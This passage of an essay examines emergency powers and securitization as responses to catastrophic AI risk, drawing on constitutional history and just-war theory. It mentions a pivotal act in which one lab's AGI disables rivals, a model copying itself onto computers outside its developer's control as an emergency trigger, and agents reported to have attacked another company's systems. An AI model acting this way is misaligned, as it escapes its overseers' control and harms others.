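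Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts nuclear extinction in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, equal and peaceful life without much new technology. Most people would probably not put those futures in the same category. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians would be a small part of that group.

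The objection's first premise appears here in an extreme form. Bostrom calculated that if there were just a 1 percent chance of 10^54 future people, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Someone who accepted this calculation and acted on it could justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most of the approach's followers of wanting to do this, but they think others could easily co-opt its logic.

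Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that a response to danger may do, and their main historical example is nuclear weapons. In the United States, the fear of sudden nuclear war led to the president alone being able to order a launch, and to unprecedented secrecy in the military and intelligence services. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer. Their conclusion is fair but incomplete, since no nuclear war followed and nobody knows how a more open arrangement would have fared.

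They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This suggests that emergency powers don't reliably save lives, but it doesn't show that they cause deaths, because a government that is coping badly may use more of them.

Their objection to Bostrom's surveillance proposal is stronger. The organizations most likely to build a civilization-ending technology are militaries, huge technology firms and powerful states, which already control the means of surveillance, so monitoring everyone else would miss the main threat. They also criticize his suggestion that a country might treat another's decision to develop an extinction-level technology as an act of aggression that justifies violating the other's sovereignty. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to destroy foreign data centers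 for similar reasons.

A person can accept Cremer and Kemp's whole critique and still want to halt superintelligence. They complain that the field dismisses bans and moratoriums too quickly. Weather modification offers an encouraging precedent. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. The precedent is weak, though, because weather modification never promised the profits that AI does.

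They want recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and win the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk. They expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping changes. They also cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more accurate individuals. That result is less helpful for deciding whether a particular training method works, since a diverse group may not find the answer if none of its members know it. Ordinary citizens are much better placed to judge which risks are worth running, and for whose benefit.

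Assemblies usually take months, and the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could come within a year. Planners will object that assemblies are therefore too slow, but even on Amodei's estimate there was time to consult the public on some questions, if probably not all of them.

### "Unprecedented" and "urgent"

Kyle Whyte, a scholar of environmental justice at the University of Michigan, observes in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2021) that people who perpetrate colonialism often defend their actions as necessary responses to a real or perceived crisis. He uses "epistemologies of crisis" for ways of knowing the world in which the present seems new, that is, presumed to be both unprecedented and urgent.

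The presumption that a crisis is unprecedented makes earlier injustices seem irrelevant, and the presumption that there is no time makes it seem unnecessary to consult the people who will bear the burden of the response. Both presumptions remove reasons to hesitate, and the planners' case against trial and error relies on both.

Both presumptions may be true of AI, and Whyte's wording allows for real crises. His criticism is most useful as a reason to ask which part of the situation is new. A machine that could outthink its makers would be new, but companies and governments have often sought unusual powers on the grounds that there is no time, and people can learn from those cases without waiting for superintelligence.

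Whyte suggests an alternative he calls an epistemology of coordination, which he finds in certain Indigenous intellectual traditions. It emphasizes moral bonds, or kinship relationships, as the source of a society's capacity to respond to constant change. People who already have obligations to one another can handle even drastic changes without excusing harm or violence. The US and Chinese governments have few bonds of this kind and could hardly create them in the middle of a crisis. That is a reason to begin early with modest arrangements, such as the planned hotline for AI incidents.

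### Treating AI as a risk

Critics of securitization need to say what should be done instead. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, proposed an alternative in his 2012 paper on climate politics, *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. Some of his colleagues saw risk as simply the new security and feared that governments would use it to make exceptional measures permanent and extend them to hypothetical dangers. Corry argued that risk has a political logic of its own. He used "riskification" to mean treating an issue as a risk to govern through precaution and resilience, whereas securitization treats it as a direct threat to defeat.

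Gaan restates the distinction in an article on climate change, where a threat is a direct cause of harm and a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. Politicians who see a threat look for an enemy and a defense, while those who see a risk look for long-term precautions.

Describing AI as a threat draws attention to a hostile laboratory or a rogue system that someone must stop, while describing it as a source of risk draws attention to poor security at the companies, models deployed before proper testing, and competition that rewards haste. A legislature can address all of these risks through inspections, incident reports, liability and licenses. Such measures can be strict even when no one claims that civilization is at stake. Aviation regulators, for example, ground whole fleets of aircraft.

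Climate politics gives some idea of how often this happens. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (Methmann and Rothe, 2012) found that debates about climate change often use apocalyptic images but rarely lead to exceptional measures, and tend to promote risk management instead. *Beyond Apocalypse* (Shao, 2025), a student essay, gives the example of China, which officially describes climate change in security terms but still handles it within normal politics.

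This evidence poses problems for both sides. It counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe reliably leads to emergency rule. But a planner can reply that atmospheric carbon dioxide has kept rising through decades of risk management, and that a similar failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Corry's colleagues also had a point that precautions against a risk can last indefinitely, because a risk may never go away, whereas an enemy can surrender. Inspectors who act under an ordinary statute at least remain subject to courts and elections.

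### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley show how much a government could do about catastrophes without putting survival above every other value. They begin by criticizing a prominent argument made by longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future should go well. Longtermists argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject this premise, and it would justify too much, because governments would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

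So Shulman and Thornley count only the people alive now. They take most of their figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next 100 years at 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

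which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one. A constant risk that adds up to 17 percent over a century comes to about 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world will have fewer than 9 billion until 2035. An average person's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore at least

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%.

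The figure is about 1 percent after a small adjustment for Americans who will die of something else first. That is ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on risks like that. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a program that cut every American's risk of dying over the decade by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth more than $3 trillion, because it would save about 340,000 lives on average.

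Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgment, and Shulman and Thornley call the figures for AI the most speculative. They also acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than later. But the case for spending more does not depend on the estimates being accurate. If the risk from AI were only 1 percent per century, a tenth of Ord's figure, an American's chance of dying from it in a decade would still be about 1 in 1,800. That is roughly half the risk from cars, which governments spend a great deal to reduce.

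Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should commit themselves to this standard in politics. They expect it to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, while being something voters could accept. The standard undercuts the first premise of the emergency argument because it lets people trade survival against other goods, as they do whenever they drive.

The method has limits as a guide to AI. It requires an estimate of how far a given measure would reduce the risk, and critics of planning doubt that anyone has one. It works better for a research budget or a stockpile of protective equipment than for a worldwide halt, which would mean lost freedoms and lost medicines that are hard to value in money. It also doesn't settle who should be able to shut down a laboratory, even if it can justify spending a trillion dollars.

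### A constructed threat can be real

A threat can be "socially constructed" and still be real. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later remark that "securityness" is a quality of how people handle threats, not of the threats themselves. Rita Floyd, a securitization theorist, defines an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival whether or not anyone has realized it (cited in E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*).

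Critics of AI alarm sometimes conflate the danger with the way people talk about it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, a public outrage far larger than the harm that sets it off. Moral panics usually come from authorities who condemn a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this one comes largely from the heads of AI companies, who advertise the power of their products by saying these products could destroy civilization.

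An executive's financial interest is a good reason to discount what the executive says, but it doesn't make the statement false. It also doesn't explain the warnings of people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build the product. Luccioni and LaCroix also object to accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face that blame "rogue" agents and so excuse a company's poor security. They have a good point about responsibility, but the attack still happened, and holding OpenAI responsible for it makes the next one less likely to do damage only if OpenAI then changes something.

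### Refusing to securitize can kill

The Copenhagen School's general preference for ordinary politics also has drawbacks, which are easiest to see in epidemics. Baele and Thomson summarize Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which found that calling the disease a security issue could raise awareness, put it high on the political agenda and release money. But it also favored national responses over international cooperation, and it shifted the work from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations that could override the civil liberties of people living with HIV.

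The response to Ebola is an example of securitization that led to milder measures. The West African epidemic began in 2013, and President Obama made it a national security priority in the summer of 2014. In September he called it a potential threat to global security and announced a military command center in Liberia to support civilian efforts. Having soldiers help with logistics and engineering is far from emergency rule. If treating Ebola as a security threat got them there sooner, it probably saved lives, and if anything Obama did so too late.

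Paul Roe thinks critics have exaggerated the harm of securitization, and some of his colleagues hold that a genuine emergency may require it. For AI, this argument is stronger than it first appears, because companies keep making decisions while a legislature debates, and people could die from that delay just as they could from a reckless intervention.

### Whose acceptance counts?

The 1998 framework makes securitization depend on an audience's acceptance, but doesn't make clear who belongs to the audience or how to tell whether it has accepted. This is a weakness in the theory, and it also creates a puzzle for the objection, because it is unclear what is undemocratic about exceptional measures if the relevant people have agreed to them.

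One answer is that a few officials can agree to measures whose burdens fall on everyone else. The audience for Aschenbrenner's Project might be Congress, or a handful of members with security clearances. A pivotal act would have no audience outside the laboratory, so it fits the theory poorly, though the objection easily applies to it. Agreement may also fade. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, criticizes the framework for considering only the moment of intervention and the speech of dominant actors. A public that accepts a measure in the week after an attack may think differently two years later, when it may no longer be asked.

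Governments can also securitize an issue through routine practices, without a speech. Baele and Thomson describe research on how practices such as border fences and shared databases gradually lead people to see migration as a danger. Secure research sites and controls on chips could lead people to see AI the same way.

The studies behind the theory also have weak methods, which critics have called the field's Achilles' heel. Researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyze, and few have used quantitative methods. The literature therefore contains many examples of securitization doing harm, as the third and fifth premises describe, but nobody has measured how often it does.

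### Ordinary politics can be captured too

Desecuritization returns a question to ordinary politics, which for AI includes some of the richest companies in the world. Luccioni and LaCroix see industry gaining under either approach. When alarm is high, people defer to insiders' expertise instead of deliberating democratically, and strict licensing or costly compliance rules may shut out smaller developers. But companies can also use the supposed novelty of AI to weaken ordinary legal obligations, and Luccioni and LaCroix say that no law yet holds developers accountable for the harms their models cause.

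A planner can fairly ask why anyone should trust such a system with human survival. One reason is that it sometimes stops the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix report that places as different as San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data center construction as they deal with public opposition and strained power grids. These governments did not suspend anybody's rights to do so. But the halts mostly concern land, electricity and water, and a company can build somewhere else, so they do not show that ordinary politics could stop a dangerous training run.

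Emergency powers would not fix regulatory capture, because the officials using them would still depend on AI companies for chips, engineers and technical advice. Secrecy would make the companies' influence harder to see. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather have governments enforce and adapt existing regulation and gather meaningful democratic input, but this helps only if governments are willing to do it.

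### A burden of justification

The objection shows that a planner must prove both that the danger is real and near, and that a particular laboratory, government or coalition needs exceptional authority to deal with it because a law, a budget or an inspection would not be enough. The more power a plan involves, the stronger the case for that authority must be. A company that invites outside evaluators to inspect its own work has very little to justify, while a team that means to disable every rival in the world would need a stronger case than anyone has yet made.

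The securitization objection cannot establish that the risk from advanced AI is low, since only evidence about the systems could do that. More frightening evidence would strengthen the case for drastic action, but it would not show who should take that action.

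## Constitutional rules for emergency powers

Many constitutions specify in advance who may take drastic action in a state of emergency, a legal condition in which an authority gains powers it lacks in normal times. People who defend such provisions agree with advocates of urgent, centralized AI plans that some dangers develop too fast for a legislature to handle. But they think concentrating authority is safe only under rules about who grants it and how it ends.

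In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Levinson and Balkin define a constitutional dictatorship as a system that lets a person or institution make binding decisions and apply them to particular cases "unhindered by timely legal checks." This definition still allows for late checks, such as a court ruling against the decision a year later. They say that republics have had such arrangements since Rome, and that the modern American presidency contains elements of one.

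### The Roman dictator

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally governed the Roman Republic, but in a crisis the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay on how democracies should respond to terrorism, describes the rules for the appointment. The consuls chose the dictator together or drew lots to decide which of them would choose, but the one who chose could not name himself. A consul who called for a dictator was handing his authority to someone else, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious.

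The Roman dictator received a particular task, typically to fight a war or put down a revolt, and served for at most six months. Nobody could extend his term. He had vast military and police powers, including power over life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money, could not judge civil cases and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and says none stayed beyond six months or used his powers to name a successor.

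The early record of the Roman dictatorship is uncertain. In *Dictatorship* (1926), an encyclopedia-style article, the German jurist Carl Schmitt cites a historian who found no authentic case of a dictator suppressing a revolt before the third century BC. In the older republic, the dictator may have been just the general who led the allied army. If so, the office proved itself mainly in wars, which have a recognizable end, and much less in domestic conflict.

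Rome had no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. From 133 BC the Senate sometimes instructed the consuls to protect the state instead, and they took this as permission to ignore legal limits when dealing with citizens they called enemies of the existing order. The consuls now gained power in an emergency, whereas before they had to give some up. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC for an indefinite period. Caesar took the office in 46 BC for one year, and his term was later extended to life. Schmitt remarks that Sulla and Caesar shared only the title with the earlier dictators.

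Ackerman admires the Roman office but would not copy it. Modern voters choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill with a temporary substitute just as a war began. Ackerman wants other ways to keep leaders from declaring emergencies for their own benefit.

### Restoring an order or founding one

Schmitt later joined the Nazi party, and Ackerman calls him a fascist thinker who used the idea of emergency to attack liberal democracy. Schmitt's classification of dictatorships is still useful. He defined dictatorship as the use of state power, free of legal constraints, to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. Any dictatorship therefore implies an idea of a normal situation, which the dictator is supposed to restore or create.

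A commissarial dictator takes office under the existing constitution and acts to preserve it, however large his powers. A sovereign dictator acts when the old legal order has gone, to create a new one. Schmitt's usual modern example of sovereign dictatorship is a national assembly that governs after a revolution until a new constitution takes effect, as in France in 1848 and Germany in 1919. A revolutionary party can also claim this role. It says it holds power only until the people can freely express their will, but it decides for itself when they can.

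Even a commissarial dictatorship can be harsh. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar Constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights and take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order. He had to inform parliament at once and withdraw the measures if it asked. The constitution also called for a law to set more detailed limits, but parliament had not passed one by June 1926. In the autumn of 1923, a military commander used the emergency powers to forbid the state parliament of Saxony to meet, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers.

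Planners usually argue like commissarial dictators, since they want to save a world that already exists, but several of their plans would create a new order. Nobody would appoint the engineers who carried out Yudkowsky's pivotal act, and one team's AGI has never had the power to decide who may network computer chips. If the team promised to step aside once humanity was ready to govern itself, it would resemble Schmitt's revolutionary party, because the team would decide when humanity was ready.

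Aschenbrenner's Project would be commissarial at home, where Congress would fund it and the president would run it under the Constitution. Foreigners would see it differently, because they would live under terms set by a government they did not elect. The global halt is most commissarial in its aim of preserving a world without superintelligence, and countries would join it by treaty through their normal procedures. But it has no natural end, and a country that refused to sign would be subject to a new authority prepared to bomb its data centers. Amodei's pacing plan leaves legislatures and courts in place, so neither of Schmitt's categories fits it well.

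A planner could object that AI will end the existing order whatever anyone does, leaving nothing to restore. This may be true, but anyone who believes it can no longer defend exceptional powers as a temporary measure to protect the constitution. They are proposing to found a new order. The democratic founders in Schmitt's examples were members of national assemblies, and an AI laboratory has no comparable mandate.

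### The case for wide discretion

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter made the classic democratic case for emergency rule in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). Levinson (2020), in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution*, calls it the most important book on the American political system of the past seventy years. Rossiter studied Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that constitutional governments had sometimes needed dictatorial powers to survive. Abraham Lincoln, for example, suspended the right to challenge detention in court in 1861, before Congress had met. Rossiter thought democracies should be willing to suspend democratic government temporarily if that was necessary to preserve it.

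He set eleven conditions. A dictatorship should begin only if it is indispensable to preserving the state and its constitution. The people who will hold the power should not decide to begin it, and whoever does should also provide for its end. While it lasts, those in charge should act under legal authority, alter no right or procedure more than the crisis requires, and make no permanent changes. They should include representatives of every group that wants to defend the constitution, and they should remain answerable for everything they do. They should not be the ones who decide when the dictatorship ends. It should not outlast the crisis, and the government should then return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

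These conditions would rule out a pivotal act, if only because the engineers would appoint themselves. A national AI project could meet most of them on paper. The hardest to meet would be the return to the earlier state of affairs, because building superintelligence would leave the government in a very different position.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, went further than Rossiter in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a defense of broad executive power after the attacks of September 11. They first argue that a competent government faces a trade-off between security and liberty. Once it has adopted every measure that improves one without reducing the other, it can gain more security only by giving up some liberty. The right balance then depends on the threat. Suppose searching bags at railway stations would prevent one death a year in quiet times and fifty during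 a bombing campaign. Travelers lose as much privacy in either case, so a government that rejects the searches in quiet times may reasonably adopt them during the campaign.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive about where the balance lies. They think courts and legislatures are at a greater disadvantage in an emergency than in normal times because they are slower and know less about the threat. This argument compares institutions and does not claim that presidents are always wise. They respond to the objection that frightened officials make bad decisions by arguing that fear can also focus attention, and that judges get frightened too.

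Governors still make similar arguments. In September, Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware vetoed a bill to cap his emergency orders at 180 days unless the legislature extended them. State law lets a governor renew such orders every 30 days without limit, and lawmakers had passed the cap unanimously. Meyer said the bill would cause a constitutional standoff just when people needed decisive action (Delaware Public Media, *Gov. Meyer vetoes limit to governor's emergency orders*, 2026). He also said that courts can already check a governor, and some groups did win settlements over pandemic restrictions. But a settlement comes long after the order, so it is a poor substitute for a limit for people harmed in the meantime. State Representative Bryan Shupe, who supported the bill, recalled that local stores had to close during the pandemic while Walmart and Home Depot stayed open, and that people lost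 their jobs.

The argument for deference is weaker for AI than for terrorism in one respect. A president's spies and police know things about terrorists that judges do not, but companies hold much of the relevant knowledge about advanced AI. Deference also discourages people from asking how much safer a measure would make them, a question that matters most when survival seems to justify any loss of liberty.

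Other defenders of emergency powers want discretion with more supervision. The legal scholars Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos respond on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment to critics who accuse them of wanting a benevolent dictator. They propose a test for courts to use in judging emergency measures, and they limit it to stable democracies where judges actively review such measures and the measures have clear deadlines.

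Some scholars would handle emergencies outside the law. Ackerman describes a suggestion by Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials who must act drastically might openly break the law, then face legal liability unless the public approved what they had done. Courts would then avoid setting precedents that later governments could use. Ackerman objects that officials who present lawbreaking as a virtue during a panic may stir up more panic and never return to the law. After a pivotal act, the people who had broken the law would also still control the AGI, so nobody could make them stand trial.

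### Rules for people in a hurry

In a 2009 article, *In Case of Emergency*, the political and legal theorist Stephen Holmes replied to the case for discretion. He observed that people who deal with emergencies for a living rely heavily on rules. Staff in a hospital emergency room follow a fixed procedure to check a patient's blood type before a transfusion, even though time is short, because people under pressure make fatal mistakes that a simple check would catch. Holmes thought governments needed such checks for the same reason.

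Holmes also doubted that security and liberty trade off as Posner and Vermeule assume. A rule that requires evidence before detention protects innocent people, but it also helps keep investigators from wasting time on the wrong suspects while the right ones remain free. If he is right, officials who drop the rule may reduce both liberty and security.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can do much of the thinking for an emergency beforehand. She thought governments had wrongly persuaded citizens that an emergency leaves no time to think. Someone who has learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation can start at once when a stranger collapses, because they already know what to do first. Her other examples include mutual-aid agreements in rural Canada and Switzerland's fallout shelters, which were meant to protect the whole population.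 She regarded the American rule that Congress must declare war as another procedure for emergencies, and thought nuclear weapons had led presidents and citizens to neglect it.

Both arguments support planning for AI emergencies and count against a leader who improvises and expects everyone to obey. Planners can point to MIRI's draft treaty, which is partly the kind of preparation Scarry recommends, because it has been published and others can criticize it. But hospital procedures are reliable because thousands of people have used them and corrected them after failures, and nobody can rehearse the arrival of superintelligence. A defender of discretion can also fairly say that a rule written for a familiar emergency may be useless in a new one.

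Some parts of an AI emergency are more familiar. Governments and companies can practice taking a data center offline and agree on who may order it and how an engineer who notices a problem should report it. OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company's computers, so they have at least one real incident to base a drill on.

### Hayek's separation of powers

Hayek thought planners could never know enough to run an economy, but he made an exception for emergencies. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, his work on constitutional design, he accepts that an invasion, a rebellion or a natural disaster may require a free society to become an organization with a common purpose for a time. Somebody must then have powers of compulsion that normally nobody has. But he warns that whoever holds such powers can easily make sure the emergency continues.

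He considered the claim, which Schmitt had made famous, that the true sovereign is whoever can declare an emergency and suspend the constitution. Hayek thought this was correct only if a person or body could declare an emergency and thereby acquire the powers for itself. His remedy, in the third volume, was to make declaring an emergency costly to the body that declares it. The procedure would go like this:

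1. The legislature keeps a small emergency committee in permanent existence, which people can reach at any hour.
2. When danger appears, the committee grants the government limited powers until the whole legislature can meet.
3. The legislature decides whether there is an emergency, what powers the government needs and for how long. If it declares one, it gives up its own normal powers and keeps only the right to revoke the emergency powers.
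4. The government acts. It may even give orders to particular people, which no one could do in normal times.
5. The legislature can restrict or revoke the powers whenever it likes.
6. After the emergency it confirms or cancels the government's measures, and can compensate people who bore the cost for everyone else.

The legislature is in the same position as the Roman consul, who could call for a dictator but not become one. Hayek's procedure can also work quickly, because the committee can act before the legislature meets. But a legislature reluctant to lose its powers may wait too long.

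In the United States, by contrast, state governors both declared emergencies and used the resulting powers during the pandemic, according to *Hayek Explains Emergency Powers*, a critical commentary from the libertarian Mises Institute. One person could start an emergency, but ending it usually took a resolution from one or both houses of the legislature. In some states, only the governor could call the legislature back into session to vote on such a resolution.

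The same commentary argues against Hayek that dividing powers between two formally separate bodies changes little when their members share the same interests or ideology. Hayek's model constitution partly avoids this problem by having two elected assemblies, one that makes general laws and another that runs the government, and allowing only the first to declare an emergency. No existing parliament works quite like that. The objection is serious where one disciplined party controls both the legislature and the cabinet.

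A legislature also needs to be able to end an emergency without the executive's consent. The Delaware bill tried to allow this through concurrent resolutions, which the governor does not have to sign. Meyer argued that resolutions lack full legal force without the governor's signature, and that the bill was therefore constitutionally defective. If he is right, Delaware would have to change its constitution to adopt Hayek's rule, because a governor who can veto the end of an emergency partly controls how long it lasts.

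### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman wanted a system that would work even when the legislature supported the president at first. Writing in 2004, he expected terrorist attacks to recur for a very long time. He feared a cycle in which each attack produced repressive laws, the laws failed to prevent the next attack, and politicians then demanded harsher ones. He did not think judges could break this cycle. In 1944 the Supreme Court had upheld the wartime detention of Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States*, with an opinion by Hugo Black, one of its greatest defenders of civil liberties. Lawyers came to despise the decision, and Congress compensated the detainees in 1988, more than forty years too late. If attacks kept coming, there might never be a calm period in which to reconsider.

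He would therefore make each extension of an emergency harder to obtain than the one before. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator."

| Stage | Approval needed | How long the powers last |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is in session, at most two if it is not |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months |
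| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80 percent | Two months |

In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman asked for these majorities in both houses of Congress and said he was not committed to the exact figures. If every senator voted, 41 opponents could end an emergency at the second vote, 31 at the third, and 21 after that. A president wanting to keep emergency powers for more than six or seven months would therefore need the support of most of the opposition.

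Ackerman expected this to affect behavior from the beginning. A president who knows he will need his opponents' votes in a few months has a reason to use his powers carefully. The governing party can hardly campaign as the country's savior if the emergency continues only because the opposition agreed to it. Each vote also forces legislators to debate whether the emergency is still necessary. A simple majority does not offer the same protection. Ackerman notes that Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its founding, under rules that let parliament renew it indefinitely by simple majority.

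The escalator applies to exceptional powers, especially detaining people without the usual evidence, for which Ackerman also wanted the state to pay compensation. A majority could still pass ordinary laws against terrorism. Similarly, a country could use emergency powers to stop an AI training run and meanwhile pass a licensing law to replace them. If the danger were permanent, 21 senators could end the emergency but could not repeal the law.

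Ackerman designed his system for terrorism, which he thought could cause panic but could not destroy an established Western democracy. He therefore wanted emergency powers to reassure the public and prevent a second attack. Planners who fear extinction might call it reckless to let a fifth of the Senate end those powers. Ackerman also admitted that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks came too often, which is a serious limitation if AI incidents become frequent.

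Other critics disliked having a separate constitution for emergencies. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were impatient with talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril, even to save it from distortion. Ackerman himself thought a constitutional amendment had no chance and hoped Congress would pass a statute instead. Congress had taken a first step with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, but he thought experience had shown that the act needed radical revision. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin reach a similar judgment in a forthcoming chapter, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), writing that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will."

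### A trigger for an AI emergency

Kevin Frazier's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), the proposal Cato cited in its reply to Sanders, warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency exists. His reforms begin with an objective trigger, a test for declaring an emergency that does not rest on an official's opinion.

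Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published in November, cites a draft law from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Cato cares less about the exact figures than about a clear threshold, because officials can use a vague one to punish companies they dislike. It also wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge.

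A count of deaths or dollars is easy to check after a disaster, but a law that requires the disaster to happen first offers no protection against extinction. If the law requires only a risk of disaster, somebody has to estimate that risk, which brings back much of the discretion. A more practical trigger might be an event that outsiders can confirm and that comes before the worst harm, such as a model copying itself onto computers its developer does not control. Legislators would have to guess which events are the right warnings, so they would probably need to revise the list often.

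Requiring a judge's approval could again delay the response. California officials proposed in November that the state be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, with court review afterward, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would be faster than holding a hearing first, but a company could lose a lot of business before a court corrected a mistake.

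Limits in a new AI law would also do little if officials could use an older law that lacks them. *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026), a Mackinac Center commentary, reports that President Trump and Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer each lost in court over emergency powers and then pursued the same goals under other statutes. The Mackinac Center is a free-market group whose legal arm had helped sue Whitmer. Michigan has 30 laws that give emergency powers to the governor and other state officials.

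## Moral tests for emergency measures

A government can follow every constitutional rule for emergencies and still do something terrible. Ackerman's escalator might allow it to keep detaining innocent people if 80 percent of legislators voted to do so, but the vote alone would not make the detention right. Philosophers have therefore tried to work out when a threat to survival permits people to break ordinary moral rules. Much of this work began with war and the rule against killing civilians.

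### Walzer's supreme emergency

Britain deliberately killed civilians when it bombed German cities in the Second World War, breaking what may be the most firmly established rule of war. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued, hesitantly, that Britain was right to break the rule while it faced a supreme emergency, by which he meant a danger that is both imminent and of an extreme kind. An ordinary defeat does not qualify, however near it is, and neither does a horrifying danger that there is still time to meet in other ways.

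*Even Dirtier Hands in War* presents the argument with a fuller list of conditions: a state may ignore the usual limits only if it is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose the war, and defeat would bring a catastrophe such as extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights.

Human extinction is obviously extreme enough. Imminence is harder to establish, because people who fear superintelligence rely on forecasts, whereas Britain in 1940 could see the German army across the Channel. The aggression condition also fits AI badly, since a company that carelessly builds a dangerous system has not attacked anyone. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer explains that people feel uneasy about preventive war because they think they can rightly fight only once someone has threatened them. A planner who wants to use force before a dangerous system exists would have to show that building one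 is already a threat.

Philosophers disagree about whether a supreme emergency can ever justify targeting civilians. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some just war theorists regard the protection of civilians as absolute, while others would override it only in extreme circumstances. Colaner objects that the exception makes just war theory paradoxical, because it says both that nobody may ever target civilians and that sometimes they may. A rule can have an exception without contradicting itself, but the exception has to stay small. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) casts doubt on this by arguing that if supreme emergencies exist, every situation that justifies war ought to be one. Either justified wars would then be very rare, or the exception would be common. In Walzer's defense, Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*,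 calls the doctrine "tightly cabined" because it covers only attacks genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat.

Even a narrow exception has a practical problem, because the people who decide whether there is a supreme emergency are usually the ones who want to break the rule. They may also go on breaking it after the danger has passed. Walzer thought Britain's emergency had ended before most of the bombing of German cities. British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden in February 1945, when Germany was plainly losing.

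*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the related question of whether an enemy could equally invoke the idea. If American officials may break the rules because a Chinese lead in superintelligence would be catastrophic, Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American lead. Each government's emergency measures would then give the other more evidence of an emergency. Walzer's two conditions do not prevent this, because both governments could sincerely believe they met them.

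### Floyd's just securitization theory

Rita Floyd has developed a longer set of tests that apply to emergency measures of every kind. Her *Symposium introduction* summarizes her just securitization theory, which she modelled on just war theory and published as a book in 2019. She uses "securitization" in a narrower sense than the Copenhagen School, because an audience's acceptance is not enough. Someone must also use measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times, largely because of the harm or violence involved.

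Her criteria cover how securitization starts, how people carry it out and how it ends:

| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat endangers, with sufficiently high probability, the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing in danger deserves protection. Human beings always do. Political orders do if they meet their members' basic needs and respect those of outsiders, and ecosystems and species do if enough people's needs depend on them |
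| Starting | Right intention | Those who act sincerely intend to protect the thing they have named |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only protection from this threat counts as good |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful options |
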